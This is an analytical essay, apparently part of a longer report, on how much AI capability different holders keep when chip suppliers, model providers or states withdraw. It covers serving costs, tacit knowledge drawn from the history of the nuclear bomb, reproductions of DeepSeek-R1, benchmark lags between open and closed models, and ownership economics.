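Whoever owns a machine pays for it whether or not anyone uses it. Take a machine that costs $175,000 a year, perhaps a $500,000 server that lasts four years, plus electricity and upkeep, and suppose it can produce 5,000 tokens a second. A year has about 31.5 million seconds. If the machine is busy 60% of the time, a million tokens cost

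$175,000 / (5,000 × 31.5 × 0.6) ≈ $1.85.

At 5% use they cost about $22, because the same bill covers one-twelfth as many tokens.

These inputs are only illustrative, and public figures for K3 are scarce. Hyperstack served K3 for $64 an hour, or about $560,000 a year. That was a spot price, the rate for spare machines that a cloud company can usually take back at short notice, so renting at that price does not provide an irrevocable capability. The table compares the two costs at the assumed speed of 5,000 tokens a second.

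| Share of capacity in use | Cost per million tokens at $175,000 a year | Cost per million tokens at $64 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1.11 | $3.56 |
| 60% | $1.85 | $5.93 |
| 20% | $5.55 | $17.78 |
| 5% | $22.20 | $71.11 |

Hosted access to K3 costs $3 per million tokens of input and $15 per million of output. On the day Moonshot published the weights, most of the seven providers on the OpenRouter service charged the same as Moonshot (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). If only output is counted, the $64 machine is cheaper than hosted access only when it is busy more than about 24% of the time.

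The assumed speed may be too low for a well-run service. LMSYS reports up to 2,633 tokens a second per chip, though this is a developer's benchmark and ordinary work is less regular. The assumed speed is certainly too high for a system serving one person. Using 16 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, vLLM reached 370 tokens a second for a single user, with a small model that predicts several tokens ahead for K3 to check. Even if such a system cost only $64 an hour and never paused, a million tokens would cost $48. Hosted providers can charge less because they process many customers' requests together, so the chips can use each weight they read from memory for several people.

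Suppose the law firm's staff send 200 million tokens a month to K3 and receive 20 million back. A hosted provider would charge 200 × $3 + 20 × $15 = $900 a month. Renting the $64-an-hour machine around the clock would cost about $46,700 a month, or about $11,300 if the firm rented it for only eight hours on each of 22 working days. If the firm bought a machine, it would pay the full price however few hours it used it.

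### What each kind of holder can do

For an individual, the cost of running a model depends mainly on its size. Someone who runs a small model with llama.cpp on a laptop they already own pays only for electricity. Almost no one can run K3 at home, but a person who keeps a copy of its files can run it later on rented chips.

The law firm could also sensibly use hosted access every day, keep a smaller open-weight model on its own server for confidential work and emergencies, and store K3 with a tested set of software. If its provider left, the firm could rent chips to run K3 from any cloud company still willing to serve it. It should practise this once or twice, because finding 16 available H200s may take longer than copying the files.

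Moonshot's licence has no clause that lets the company end a user's permission, though it requires users to obey the law. A business that sells access to K3 needs a separate agreement if its group's revenue exceeds $20 million over twelve months, so Moonshot has more influence over large hosting companies than over firms that run the model for themselves. The law firm's translations go to clients, so its use is not purely "internal" as Moonshot defines the word. But it would have to display the name "Kimi K3" only if its service had more than 100 million monthly users or earned more than $20 million a month.

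A state can keep its machines much busier by sharing them among ministries. If twenty ministries each bought enough chips to run K3, most would probably leave them idle at night and for much of the day. Sharing a few machines could raise use from 5% to 60% and cut the cost of each token to a twelfth. The ministries would then depend on whoever ran the shared machines, and a single order or power cut could affect them all. A government could reduce that risk by splitting the machines between two sites, one with Nvidia chips and the other with AMD's or Huawei's, and paying engineers to keep the same models working on both.

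## Published research and practical know-how

Papers and manuals are nearly impossible to revoke, but an organization can lose practical skill much more easily, because its engineers can leave. Engineers who keep the same models running on two makers' chips, for example, learn a great deal that no manual contains.

### What nobody can unpublish

In 1979 the American magazine *The Progressive* planned to print an article by Howard Morland, who had tried to work out how a hydrogen bomb is designed. The US Department of Energy sued to stop publication but ultimately failed. According to the sociologist MacKenzie in *Knowing Machines*, the lawsuit drew attention to the article and in effect confirmed some of Morland's inferences. A student then found a detailed report on hydrogen bombs on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, because somebody had declassified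 it by mistake.

Thousands of people may save copies of an AI paper in its first week. A government that wanted to recall all the copies would have no list of who has them.

US export regulations mostly exempt published research. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified technology and software fall outside the regulations once somebody has made them available to the public without restricting their further spread. Posting them on an open website is enough. The exemption also covers a manuscript that an author sends to a foreign co-author or a journal, provided the author intends it to become public if accepted. The Code of Federal Regulations' *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* (2021) also exempts the results of fundamental research that somebody intends to publish.

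But the government can narrow the exemption. Some published encryption software is still controlled, and a 2020 exception keeps controls on files posted online that a computer-controlled machine tool can use directly to make a gun. Officials could write a similar exception for code that trains powerful models, since that code is also closer to machine instructions than to an essay. Researchers would probably challenge it as a restriction on speech, and it would not affect copies already abroad.

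The exemption also covers only what is public. An American engineer who flies to Lyon to explain what a paper leaves out may need a licence if her explanation contains controlled technology. Patents can also restrict the use of published methods. Since 2019, Google has held an American patent on the transformer, the design behind most current language models, though it is not known to have sued anyone over it.

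### Copying the American bomb

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that a technology can partly disappear even if its principles are public. People can write down, store and copy explicit knowledge. Tacit knowledge is skill that they cannot fully put into words, such as how to ride a bicycle, and they mostly pass it on by working together. If weapons designers stopped work for perhaps two generations and trained no successors, their tacit knowledge might vanish. Anyone who then wanted a bomb would have to reinvent much of it, even with the old diagrams.

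The physicists who built the first atomic bombs underestimated how much they would have to learn. The two sociologists recount in The Independent that Eugene Wigner advised his fellow physicist Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. Robert Oppenheimer, who became the laboratory's director, thought that about six theorists might solve the theoretical problems. Less than three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of around 3,000, many of them working on engineering that had looked trivial in advance.

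The Soviet Union then tried to copy the result. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who spied for Moscow, supplied a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The Soviet team still needed four years, slightly longer than the original project had taken. Its leader, Yuli Khariton, said that his scientists had to repeat all the calculations and experiments.

Britain had a better start, because more than twenty members of its wartime mission had worked at Los Alamos. But none of them knew how to make a crucible that could hold molten plutonium without reacting with it. The British took five years and changed the design they had meant to copy.

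The length of these delays is weaker evidence than it looks, because both countries also had to produce plutonium, which would have taken years even if they had known exactly how to assemble a bomb. Khariton's remark and the crucibles are more persuasive because they concern knowledge rather than materials. However, the first test in every foreign programme seems to have worked, which MacKenzie and Spinardi accept as evidence against a strong version of their view. MacKenzie and Spinardi, who interviewed nearly fifty current and former laboratory staff, also warn that some designers' testimony about the importance of judgement was part of a campaign against a ban on nuclear tests.

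They concede that reinvention would be easier than invention, because people would know it was possible, could borrow skills from civilian nuclear power and conventional explosives, and might settle for a cruder bomb. "Uninvention" here means that a technology becomes slow and expensive to recover. In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, Ritchie (2023) therefore treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as only one part of dismantling a weapons programme, alongside the loss of its materials and institutions.

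### What AI developers can write down

Much of what bomb makers could not write down was physical. In one bonding process, they found no instrument as good as the human eye at telling when a metal surface was clean. Batches of material varied, and two weapons of the same design could differ.

A training program is much easier to copy because a computer can carry out its instructions without anyone explaining what the author meant. Its settings are in a file, and the machines log what happened at each step. In 2022 Meta published the logbook of its 175-billion-parameter OPT model along with the code. Engineers had noted when the training became unstable, what they changed and whether it helped. They had restarted the run by hand at least 35 times because of hardware failures. A new team could learn from those notes without meeting the engineers.

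Model weights also preserve the result of a team's know-how. If a ministry's whole AI team resigned, the ministry could still run its model, and its next team could measure within hours whether a repair had worked, a check that weapons designers lack under a test ban.

Some skills are still hard to write down. Experienced people notice that a training run is going wrong before the measurements clearly show it, and they have a sense of which of twenty possible experiments is worth a month of computing. Logs record the experiment they chose but rarely why they rejected the others.

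MacKenzie and Spinardi imagine the whole world stopping work, but most holders of AI face a different threat. Thousands of people elsewhere will go on training models, but the ministry may be unable to hire any of them, and so could lose a skill that is still common in the rest of the world.

### Reproducing DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, along with its weights and a paper on its training. Researchers elsewhere began trying to reproduce it almost immediately, so R1 is a good test of how much others can learn from a paper.

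The method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) is fairly simple to state. The model writes 16 answers to a question, and a program gives each a reward, r, of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. (A second reward, for the format of the answer, does not matter here.) The training procedure, called GRPO, then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

advantage = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

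If 4 of the 16 answers are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each right answer gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The procedure then adjusts the weights to make the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. DeepSeek applied this kind of reinforcement learning, or training by reward, to its V3 base model to produce R1-Zero. The model's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. To make R1, DeepSeek added training on worked examples and a further round of reinforcement learning.

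DeepSeek also reported some of its failures. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which uses R1 as a case study, counts two abandoned attempts in the original report. One scored each step of the reasoning separately, and the other searched through partial solutions, as game-playing programs do. A laboratory that read about them could avoid spending months on the same ideas.

But DeepSeek withheld the training data and many of the settings, as noted in *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1*, a survey of reproductions (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025). One group of projects got round this by giving R1 problems, keeping the answers that passed a check, and training a smaller model to imitate them. DeepSeek had done the same with 800,000 examples of its own, which it did not release. The table shows scores for models with 32 billion parameters, all from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family.

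| Project | Training examples | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 800,000 | 72.6 |
| Light-R1 | About 79,000 | 73.0 |
| OpenThoughts | 114,000 | 68.0 |
| s1K-1.1 | 1,000 | 56.7 |

Light-R1 matched DeepSeek with a tenth of the examples, though the three outside projects had the advantage of starting from a version of Qwen that already followed instructions. Only Light-R1 and one other project in the survey reported properly removing popular test questions from their training data, so some of the other scores may be too high. Even so, R1's published weights gave outsiders much of what the paper had left out. They could copy the model's way of reasoning without knowing how DeepSeek had produced it.

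Smaller models were harder to match. In an early result reported in the survey by Zhang and colleagues, the 7-billion-parameter model from Open-R1, a Hugging Face project, scored 36.7, while DeepSeek's model of the same size scored 55.5. *How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities* (2025) calls Open-R1's results competitive with R1, which is a generous description of that early result.

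Other teams repeated the reinforcement learning itself, which is a stricter test of the R1 paper. *DAPO* (2025) describes an attempt by a team from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong. The team applied plain GRPO to Qwen2.5-32B and scored 30 on AIME 2024, whereas DeepSeek had scored 47 with the same base model. The team suspected that the R1 paper had omitted critical details and looked for its own fixes.

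Some of its remedies concerned long answers. The program cut off any answer above a maximum length and penalised it, even if the reasoning so far was sound. Ignoring such answers raised the score to 36, and other changes brought it to 42. The biggest gain, from 42 to 50, came from discarding questions that the model always got right or always got wrong. If all 16 answers to a question earn the same reward, none has an advantage over the others, and the model learns nothing from the question.

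Another change shows how much can depend on a number that a paper leaves out. GRPO uses a setting called ε to limit how far a single update can raise the probability of a token. At the usual value of 0.2, a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 0.01 × 1.2 = 1.2%, so unusual lines of reasoning stay rare. *DAPO* raised ε to 0.28 for increases in probability. DeepSeek's original paper gave no value, but a later, expanded version of *DeepSeek-R1* puts ε at 10 for R1's first stage of reinforcement learning, which would allow a rise to 11%, and says that the setting "plays a crucial role in training". DeepSeek could easily have written down the number in January, so the omission was due to secrecy or haste rather than tacit knowledge.

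The *DAPO* team beat DeepSeek's score eight weeks after the R1 paper appeared, and published its code and data. Like the British bomb makers, the team had reinvented part of the design, but in weeks rather than years. But it worked at a much smaller scale than DeepSeek. DeepSeek's base model has 671 billion parameters, while the reinforcement-learning reproductions surveyed by Zhang and colleagues used models with 1.5 to 32 billion. These reproductions confirm that the method works, but don't show that an outside team could have trained R1 at full size from the paper.

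### AI agents that work from papers

An AI agent that could read a paper and get its method working would reduce the need for experienced staff. In April 2025 OpenAI published PaperBench, which gives agents 20 recent machine-learning papers and asks them to write the code and repeat the experiments without seeing the original code. The work is graded on 8,316 separate items. The best agent, which used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0% on average. On three of the papers, doctoral students in machine learning scored 41.4% after 48 hours of work, compared with 26.6% for OpenAI's o1 model.

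Agents do much better when they have the original code. In CORE-Bench, a test from Princeton University, agents must install and run the programs behind published papers and then answer questions about the results. The best agent scored about 21% on the hardest level in 2024. In December 2025, an agent built on Claude Opus 4.5 scored 95% after one of the test's creators corrected errors in the grading, and he declared the test solved.

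The two tests measure different things, so the gap between 21% and 95% doesn't measure how much having the code helps. Agents have also improved a great deal since PaperBench appeared, so its first scores are a poor guide to what they could do by late 2026. But CORE-Bench does suggest that running someone else's finished code now takes little patience or experience, though it used to take some of both. A holder should therefore save the code with the paper whenever the authors publish it.

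A holder who replaces an engineer with a hosted agent depends on the agent's provider, which may limit the agent's help with building AI, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5. Running an open-weight agent on the holder's own chips avoids this dependence.

### What laboratories no longer publish

Agents can reproduce only published methods, and leading laboratories have become more secretive. Google researchers published the transformer architecture in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it declined to disclose the model's size, training data or the computing power used, citing competition and safety. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun delaying "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months.

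The best data on this trend come from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which a Stanford-led team scores large developers out of 100 for what they disclose about their models. The average rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to 40 in December 2025. The team changed its criteria and the list of companies between editions, so part of the fall may come from stricter marking. The index measures disclosure about products and doesn't count research papers.

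When developers keep new research secret, anyone who has saved the older papers still has them. But their knowledge becomes outdated, much as a saved model does, unless companies such as DeepSeek continue to publish.

### Keeping the people

Engineers carry unpublished knowledge between laboratories when they change jobs. In California, where many of the leading companies are based, the law voids most agreements that stop an employee from joining a competitor, so companies compete for staff with money. In the summer of 2025 Meta hired several researchers from OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, claimed that Meta had offered signing bonuses of $100 million. British law allows such agreements if they are reasonable, and Google DeepMind has reportedly kept some departing staff in London from working for rivals for up to a year.

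Trade secret law is better at stopping people from taking documents than from using their experience. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing confidential files about the company's AI computing systems. The files left traces investigators could find. An engineer who remembers that an approach failed is much harder to prosecute, and courts generally let employees use their general skill in a new job.

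Governments can also restrict travel by people with know-how. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, and The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had been required to hand in their passports. Such limits, like China's draft export controls, help the state retain know-how, but they make access to it less secure for a foreign company that relies on Chinese engineers.

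A holder can't own its staff, so it has to make each of them easier to replace. It can have two people learn every important task and record problems in its logs as openly as Meta did. It also has to give staff regular practice, such as retraining a small model every few months, because people lose skills they don't use.

### Papers without chips

Suppose a university has saved every paper and program it could find, but has only eight suitable chips. DeepSeek reported that the additional training for R1 took about 147,000 chip-hours, and that its V3 base model had taken about 2.79 million. It used H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. Dividing by the number of chips gives a rough idea of the time required:

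| Chips | Additional training for R1 | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.1 years | 40 years |
| 64 | 96 days | 5 years |
| 1,000 | 6 days | 116 days |

These times are too optimistic for small holders. They are calculated as if the work divided perfectly among the chips, and eight chips do not have enough memory to train a model of this size. The base-model figure also excludes DeepSeek's earlier experiments, from which its staff presumably learned much of what they know.

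The university could skip training the base model, because DeepSeek has published its weights. It could also repeat the method on a small scale. TinyZero, a project from the University of California, Berkeley, used reinforcement learning to teach a 3-billion-parameter model an arithmetic game, and its developers put the cost at under $30 of rented computing. Students who do this learn how the method behaves and fails. They could then advise a ministry on whether a supplier's claims were plausible, or join a team with more chips and contribute within weeks.

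They could not find out which settings work at full size, because some faults appear only at that size. American weapons designers had a similar problem between 1958 and 1961, when a voluntary moratorium stopped nuclear tests. Several of them told MacKenzie and Spinardi that people came to trust their computer models more as the pause went on, especially after some senior staff left. A later underground test showed that the designers had badly underestimated how ageing affected many of their weapons. The university could guard against this overconfidence by sending researchers to work on somebody else's large cluster for part of each year, for as long as its owner allowed it.

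## What a holder keeps after suppliers withdraw

A university with every published paper but only eight chips cannot train a large model. Chips, model weights and software are each just as limited on their own.

### The scarcest part sets the limit

Suppose a hospital uses an open-weight model to draft reports on scans. Its chips could handle 2,000 scans a day and its software 1,200, but it has only enough trained staff to supervise 500. It can therefore process

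min(2,000, 1,200, 500) = 500 scans a day.

Economists call such assets complements, because each is worth little without the others. Buying more chips would not help this hospital, but training more staff would. If it lost the weights, it would process no scans, however many chips and trained staff it had. *Build for the Off Switch*, an essay on AI and electricity, adds the site, the grid connection and the meter to the list of things a holder must control.

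Software or skill is often scarcer than the chips and models that buyers tend to think about. In a 2026 survey of more than 1,410 developers by Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, 51% of organisations that adopted open models got them into production, compared with 63% for closed models (Business Standard, 2026). Mozilla blamed tooling and trust rather than the models' abilities. It campaigns for open models, so it had no reason to exaggerate their problems. But organisations that choose open models may also attempt harder projects, which would explain some of the gap.

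A holder who is short of chips can switch to a smaller, less capable model. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* gives Mozilla's September 2026 figures from an index that combines several tests. The best open model that fits on one server scored 52.6, about 10 points below the best closed model, and the best that fits on one GPU scored 40, about 23 points below. The strongest open model, Kimi K3, was three points behind the best closed model, but Mozilla lists 64 or more AI chips in its set-up for serving it.

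### Running a model and improving one

A small team can keep a finished model running, but making a better one takes training compute and people who know how to use it. A ministry that bought 5,000 chips but hired nobody with training experience could not do it. A holder that lacks either the compute or the people has to wait for somebody else to publish better weights.

Owners of older chips have so far been able to get better results by running newer models. The RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022, can hold a model of about 27 billion parameters at 4 bits per weight, according to the research group Epoch AI. In October 2023 it could run Mistral 7B, which scored 18% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions on which guessing scores 25%. By April 2025 it could run Microsoft's Phi 4 Reasoning Plus, which scored 69%. Developers sometimes tune small models to well-known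 tests, so the real improvement was probably smaller. Still, a holder who can't buy new chips may get better results for years if they can still get new weights.

Open models need not all come from one country. Chinese developers led in open models for most of 2026, but in October Nvidia and the American company Reflection released models that firms can run on their own servers, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready*. If the Chinese government stopped new releases from its developers, holders elsewhere could switch to these models.

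### Five holders compared

The table gives the retained capability, R(t), of five holders after one party withdraws completely. Capability here means the AI work a holder does today with its current model, so the figures exclude any improvement. The host state is the country where the machines are. An asterisk marks an entry based on a published source, and the rest are judgements.

| Holder | Who withdraws | After one day | After one year | After five years |
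|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person with a workstation | Model provider | 100%* | 100%* | 100%* |
| Person with a workstation | Chip supplier | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Person with a workstation | Host state | 100%, or 0% if found | 100%, or 0% if found | 100%, or 0% if found |
| Hospital with an open model on site | Model provider | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Hospital with an open model on site | Chip supplier | 100% | 50–100% | 50% |
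| Hospital with an open model on site | Host state | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Middle-sized state with imported chips | Model provider | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Middle-sized state with imported chips | Chip supplier | 100% | 91–97% | 62–86% |
| Middle-sized state with imported chips | Host state | 100% at home, 0% abroad | 100% at home, 0% abroad | 100% at home, 0% abroad |
| Laboratory training open models on restricted hardware | Model provider | 100% (own model) | 100% (own model) | 100% (own model) |
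| Laboratory training open models on restricted hardware | Chip supplier | 100% | 91–97% | 62–86% |
| Laboratory training open models on restricted hardware | Host state | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Company with its own chip designs and models | Model provider | 100% (own model) | 100% (own model) | 100% (own model) |
| Company with its own chip designs and models | Chip supplier | 100% | 91–97% | 62–86% |
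| Company with its own chip designs and models | Host state | 0%* | 0% | 0% |

The person's first row is based on *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which describes open-weight models as a dependable base that "providers can’t change or deprecate". The same should be true for the hospital and the state, but there is no well-documented case of either losing a provider in this way.

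The chip-supplier rows assume that the larger holders can't get replacements, because export rules can cover resale too, but the person can probably find a used gaming card. The ranges for the state, the laboratory and the company use the wear rates of 3% and 9% a year from the Johor company example.

The hospital does worse because it has so few chips. Suppose it has two servers with eight chips each and a model that needs all eight. At those rates it would lose between 0.5 and 1.4 chips in the first year, and a single failure stops one server. After five years it would have 10 to 14 working chips, enough to fill one server but not two. It could use the remaining chips only to run a smaller model.

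The zeros are based on the assumption that a state orders a holder to stop all its AI work and the holder obeys. The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed that a company can comply with such an order within hours, but it covered only two models and lasted less than three weeks. An order to stop everything for five years would be far more drastic, and no government has issued one to a leading developer.

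The table does not show the main advantage of the laboratory and the company, which is that they can train new models. The United States has restricted chip exports to China since October 2022. Chinese models have nevertheless trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months, by Epoch AI's count. This is only weak evidence about a complete cut-off, because Chinese companies could still buy weaker chips and rent better ones abroad. The newsletter *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* reports that the Chinese company Z.ai trained its GLM-5 model entirely on Huawei chips. If that is right, a laboratory could lose all access to Nvidia chips and still improve its models.

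Moonshot might also depend on its rivals through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. American security agencies alleged in September 2026 that Moonshot had used data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, a claim that Mozilla's report calls "asserted, and unshown", according to Tom's Hardware. If the allegation is true and Anthropic managed to block distillation, Moonshot would keep K3 but lose a cheap source of training data for its successor.

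A company that designs its own chips still needs someone to make them. Google develops its TPU processors with Broadcom, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s. If either supplier stopped, Google would keep the TPUs it had, but plans that relied on that growth would be at risk within months.

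### Falling behind without losing anything

A hospital that freezes its model in 2026 can still draft the same reports just as well in 2028. It loses nothing in absolute terms, but it falls behind as other hospitals get better models. R(t) does not measure this relative loss.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, gives a rough idea of the size. The best available score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, by Epoch's estimate. At that rate, freezing a model for two years costs

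2 × 14 = 28 points.

On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), GPT-4 (March 2023) scores 126 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150, a difference of 24. After two years, the frozen model would be further behind the best model than GPT-4 was behind GPT-5. This estimate assumes that progress continues at the same speed, and index points don't directly measure usefulness. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a November 2026 test of six models on real tasks from its own office. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees.

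The relative loss matters more when the holder has an opponent, and it is especially damaging in cyber defence. In October 2026 Epoch reported that the open model GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each, after the fixes were public but before users had received them (Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists the study). A bank that searches its code with a two-year-old model may miss flaws that an attacker's newer model finds.

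Similarly, a trading fund makes money by noticing a wrong price before others do, so a rival's better model can take away the profit even if the fund's own forecasts are as accurate as before. A system that plans air defences may work well against last year's drones but fail against drones with better software.

Translation, transcription and invoice sorting have no opponent. A contract does not become harder to translate when a rival law firm buys a better model, although clients may eventually prefer the rival if its translations are cheaper or better. The hospital is somewhere in between, because its scans are no harder to read, but patients could reasonably go elsewhere and regulators might raise the standard they expect.

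A model that no longer gets updates also becomes outdated for some work. A tax adviser's model will lack next year's rates, and the hospital's will lack information about new drugs. Staff can often supply current documents with each request, but a model that reasons poorly about unfamiliar rules will still make mistakes.

*Build for the Off Switch* argues that most companies lose less than they expect when they stop using the newest models, because their advantage comes from their data, judgement and ways of working. This is an opinion, plausible for a translation firm but much less so for a bank's security team.

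### How far open models trail

A holder who can keep downloading new open models falls behind much more slowly than one with a frozen model. Epoch AI estimates that the best open model lagged the best model of any kind by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026, up from three months in its October 2025 estimate. For each day in that period, it took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind had not been significantly better.

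The May estimate is generous to open models because it counts a model as having caught up if there is at least a 5% chance that it is ahead. The lag grows to six months if the open model must have the higher score. Epoch found an average gap of 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. At 14 points a year, 8 points take nearly seven months, so six months is probably a better estimate than four. Epoch adds that its method may understate the gap, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and closed laboratories do not always release their best models.

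Other estimates measure the lag only on the day an open model comes out. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* reports that Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who studies language models, found that most open models were two to six months behind at release. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1, the closed model it matched. It was still the best open model on 3 December 2026, but the lag had grown to 93 days because time had passed. Release-day figures therefore make open models look closer to closed models than they are for most of the year.

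All these estimates concern the strongest open models, which most people can't run at home. In August 2025 Epoch AI looked at what would fit on Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card that cost under $2,500. It assumed 4-bit weights, set aside memory for about 8,000 tokens of text, and arrived at a limit of around 40 billion parameters. It then fitted one trend line to the best models that fit on a gaming card and another to the best models of any size. The average distance between the lines depended on the test:

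| Test | Average lag of models that fit on a gaming card |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (a combination of tests) | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 7.3 months |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena (users choose the better of two answers) | 12.4 months |

The lag was longest when measured by people's preferences, which suggests that the small models were better at exams than at ordinary conversation. The assumption of 6.6 gibibytes of memory for an answer also favours them. Epoch notes that reasoning models can write 20,000 tokens in an answer, which would need about 15 gibibytes and, by the same formula, cut the largest model the card can hold to about 25 billion parameters. These figures were more than a year old by December 2026 and may have changed in either direction.

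In July 2026, AISI reported that open-weight models trailed closed ones in hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In a longer test, models had to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI treats the longer tests as weaker evidence because there were few of them and the network had no human defenders.

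By October, the best open model was six to seven months behind closed models on the ECI for cyber tasks, according to Epoch AI. Kimi K3, which AISI had not yet tested in July, did not close the gap. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by AISI and the US government's AI testing centre, found it significantly less capable than the newest closed models. A lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability if capabilities jump in that time, as they did in April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the biggest advances in hacking that AISI had seen.

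### Whether inference compute matters more than weights

A model's capability depends on its weights, the main focus of these comparisons, and on how much inference compute the holder uses for each problem. A reasoning model can write thousands of tokens, check its work and start again, and many copies can try the same problem at once.

Suppose one attempt to find a software flaw succeeds 1% of the time, and a program can tell whether it has succeeded. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n succeeds is

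1 − 0.99^n.

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is 63% in 100 attempts and almost 100% in 1,000. Two holders with identical weights could get very different results if one had a thousand times as many chips. If problems like this become typical, saving weights will protect a holder less, because chips are harder to replace than weights and easier for others to restrict.

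AISI's long hacking test supports this objection only in part. It allowed each run up to 100 million tokens and recorded the model's progress as it used them. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled with tokens left. More attempts don't help if a model has no chance of completing a step. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill or the ability to follow a long plan.

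Cheap tokens did not make up for weaker weights either. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so one Opus run cost as much as about 71 V4-Pro runs. On average, V4-Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that had not been among the best at hacking. However, AISI averaged the results of ten runs per model, and the best of 71 V4-Pro runs might have gone further.

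Inference compute is thus another complement to weights, and holders who stop buying chips quickly see their share of it shrink. According to Epoch AI, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power grew 2.6-fold. Capacity grew faster because Epoch's measure also includes memory and the connections between chips, which newer hardware has improved. A holder with 1% of that capacity who bought no chips that year would have ended it with about 0.22% (1 / 4.6).

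That would hardly affect the hospital, which has the same 500 scans to read each day. The bank is more exposed if attackers can pay for 1,000 attempts at every flaw in its software. It can search for the flaws first, but if it has too few chips, it will have to rent more from a provider that can refuse.

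## From ownership to economic power

An owner of AI capability can get better terms from suppliers or charge others for something scarce. A bank that has to rent chips from a provider that can refuse negotiates the price from a weak position, even if the provider never refuses. If AI eventually does most of the work that people now do for wages, the owners of the machines may also collect most of the income.

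### A fallback that the firm never uses

A customer and an AI provider can sign a contract that sets a price per token, but they can't foresee every new model, change of owner or government order. In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986), the economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart defined the owner of an asset as the party who decides how to use it when the contract doesn't specify this. One of their examples was an insurance agent's list of clients. An agent who leaves loses the clients if the insurer owns the list, but he can take them to another insurer if he owns it himself, which gives the first insurer a reason to treat him well.

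Hart and John Moore extended the theory to many people and assets in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (1990). They described ownership as the power to exclude others from an asset, and concluded that two assets that are useless apart should have the same owner. Otherwise, either owner can demand better terms by threatening to withhold their asset. A hospital has this problem if it owns a server but needs a vendor's key to decrypt the model on it.

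Suppose hosted AI is worth 100 a year to a firm and costs the provider nothing to supply, and the two have equal bargaining power. If the firm has no fallback, both get nothing unless they agree, so they split the 100. The firm pays 50 and keeps 50. Now suppose it also owns a model that would bring in 50 a year after running costs. An agreement adds only 50 to what the firm could get alone, and the two split that amount. The firm keeps

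50 + (100 − 50) / 2 = 75,

and its bill falls to 25. It still uses the hosted model every day and never switches on its own. But any money it spends on keeping the fallback ready comes out of the extra 25, so a firm that pays 30 a year for an idle server and someone to look after it would lose money on the bargain.

Grossman and Hart cared most about the effect on investment. Suppose the firm has to spend 60 a year on preparing its data and training its staff before AI is useful. Without a fallback, it would keep only 50, so it would not invest, even though the firm and the provider together would gain 40. If the same preparation also makes the firm's own model usable, the firm keeps 75 and gains 15.

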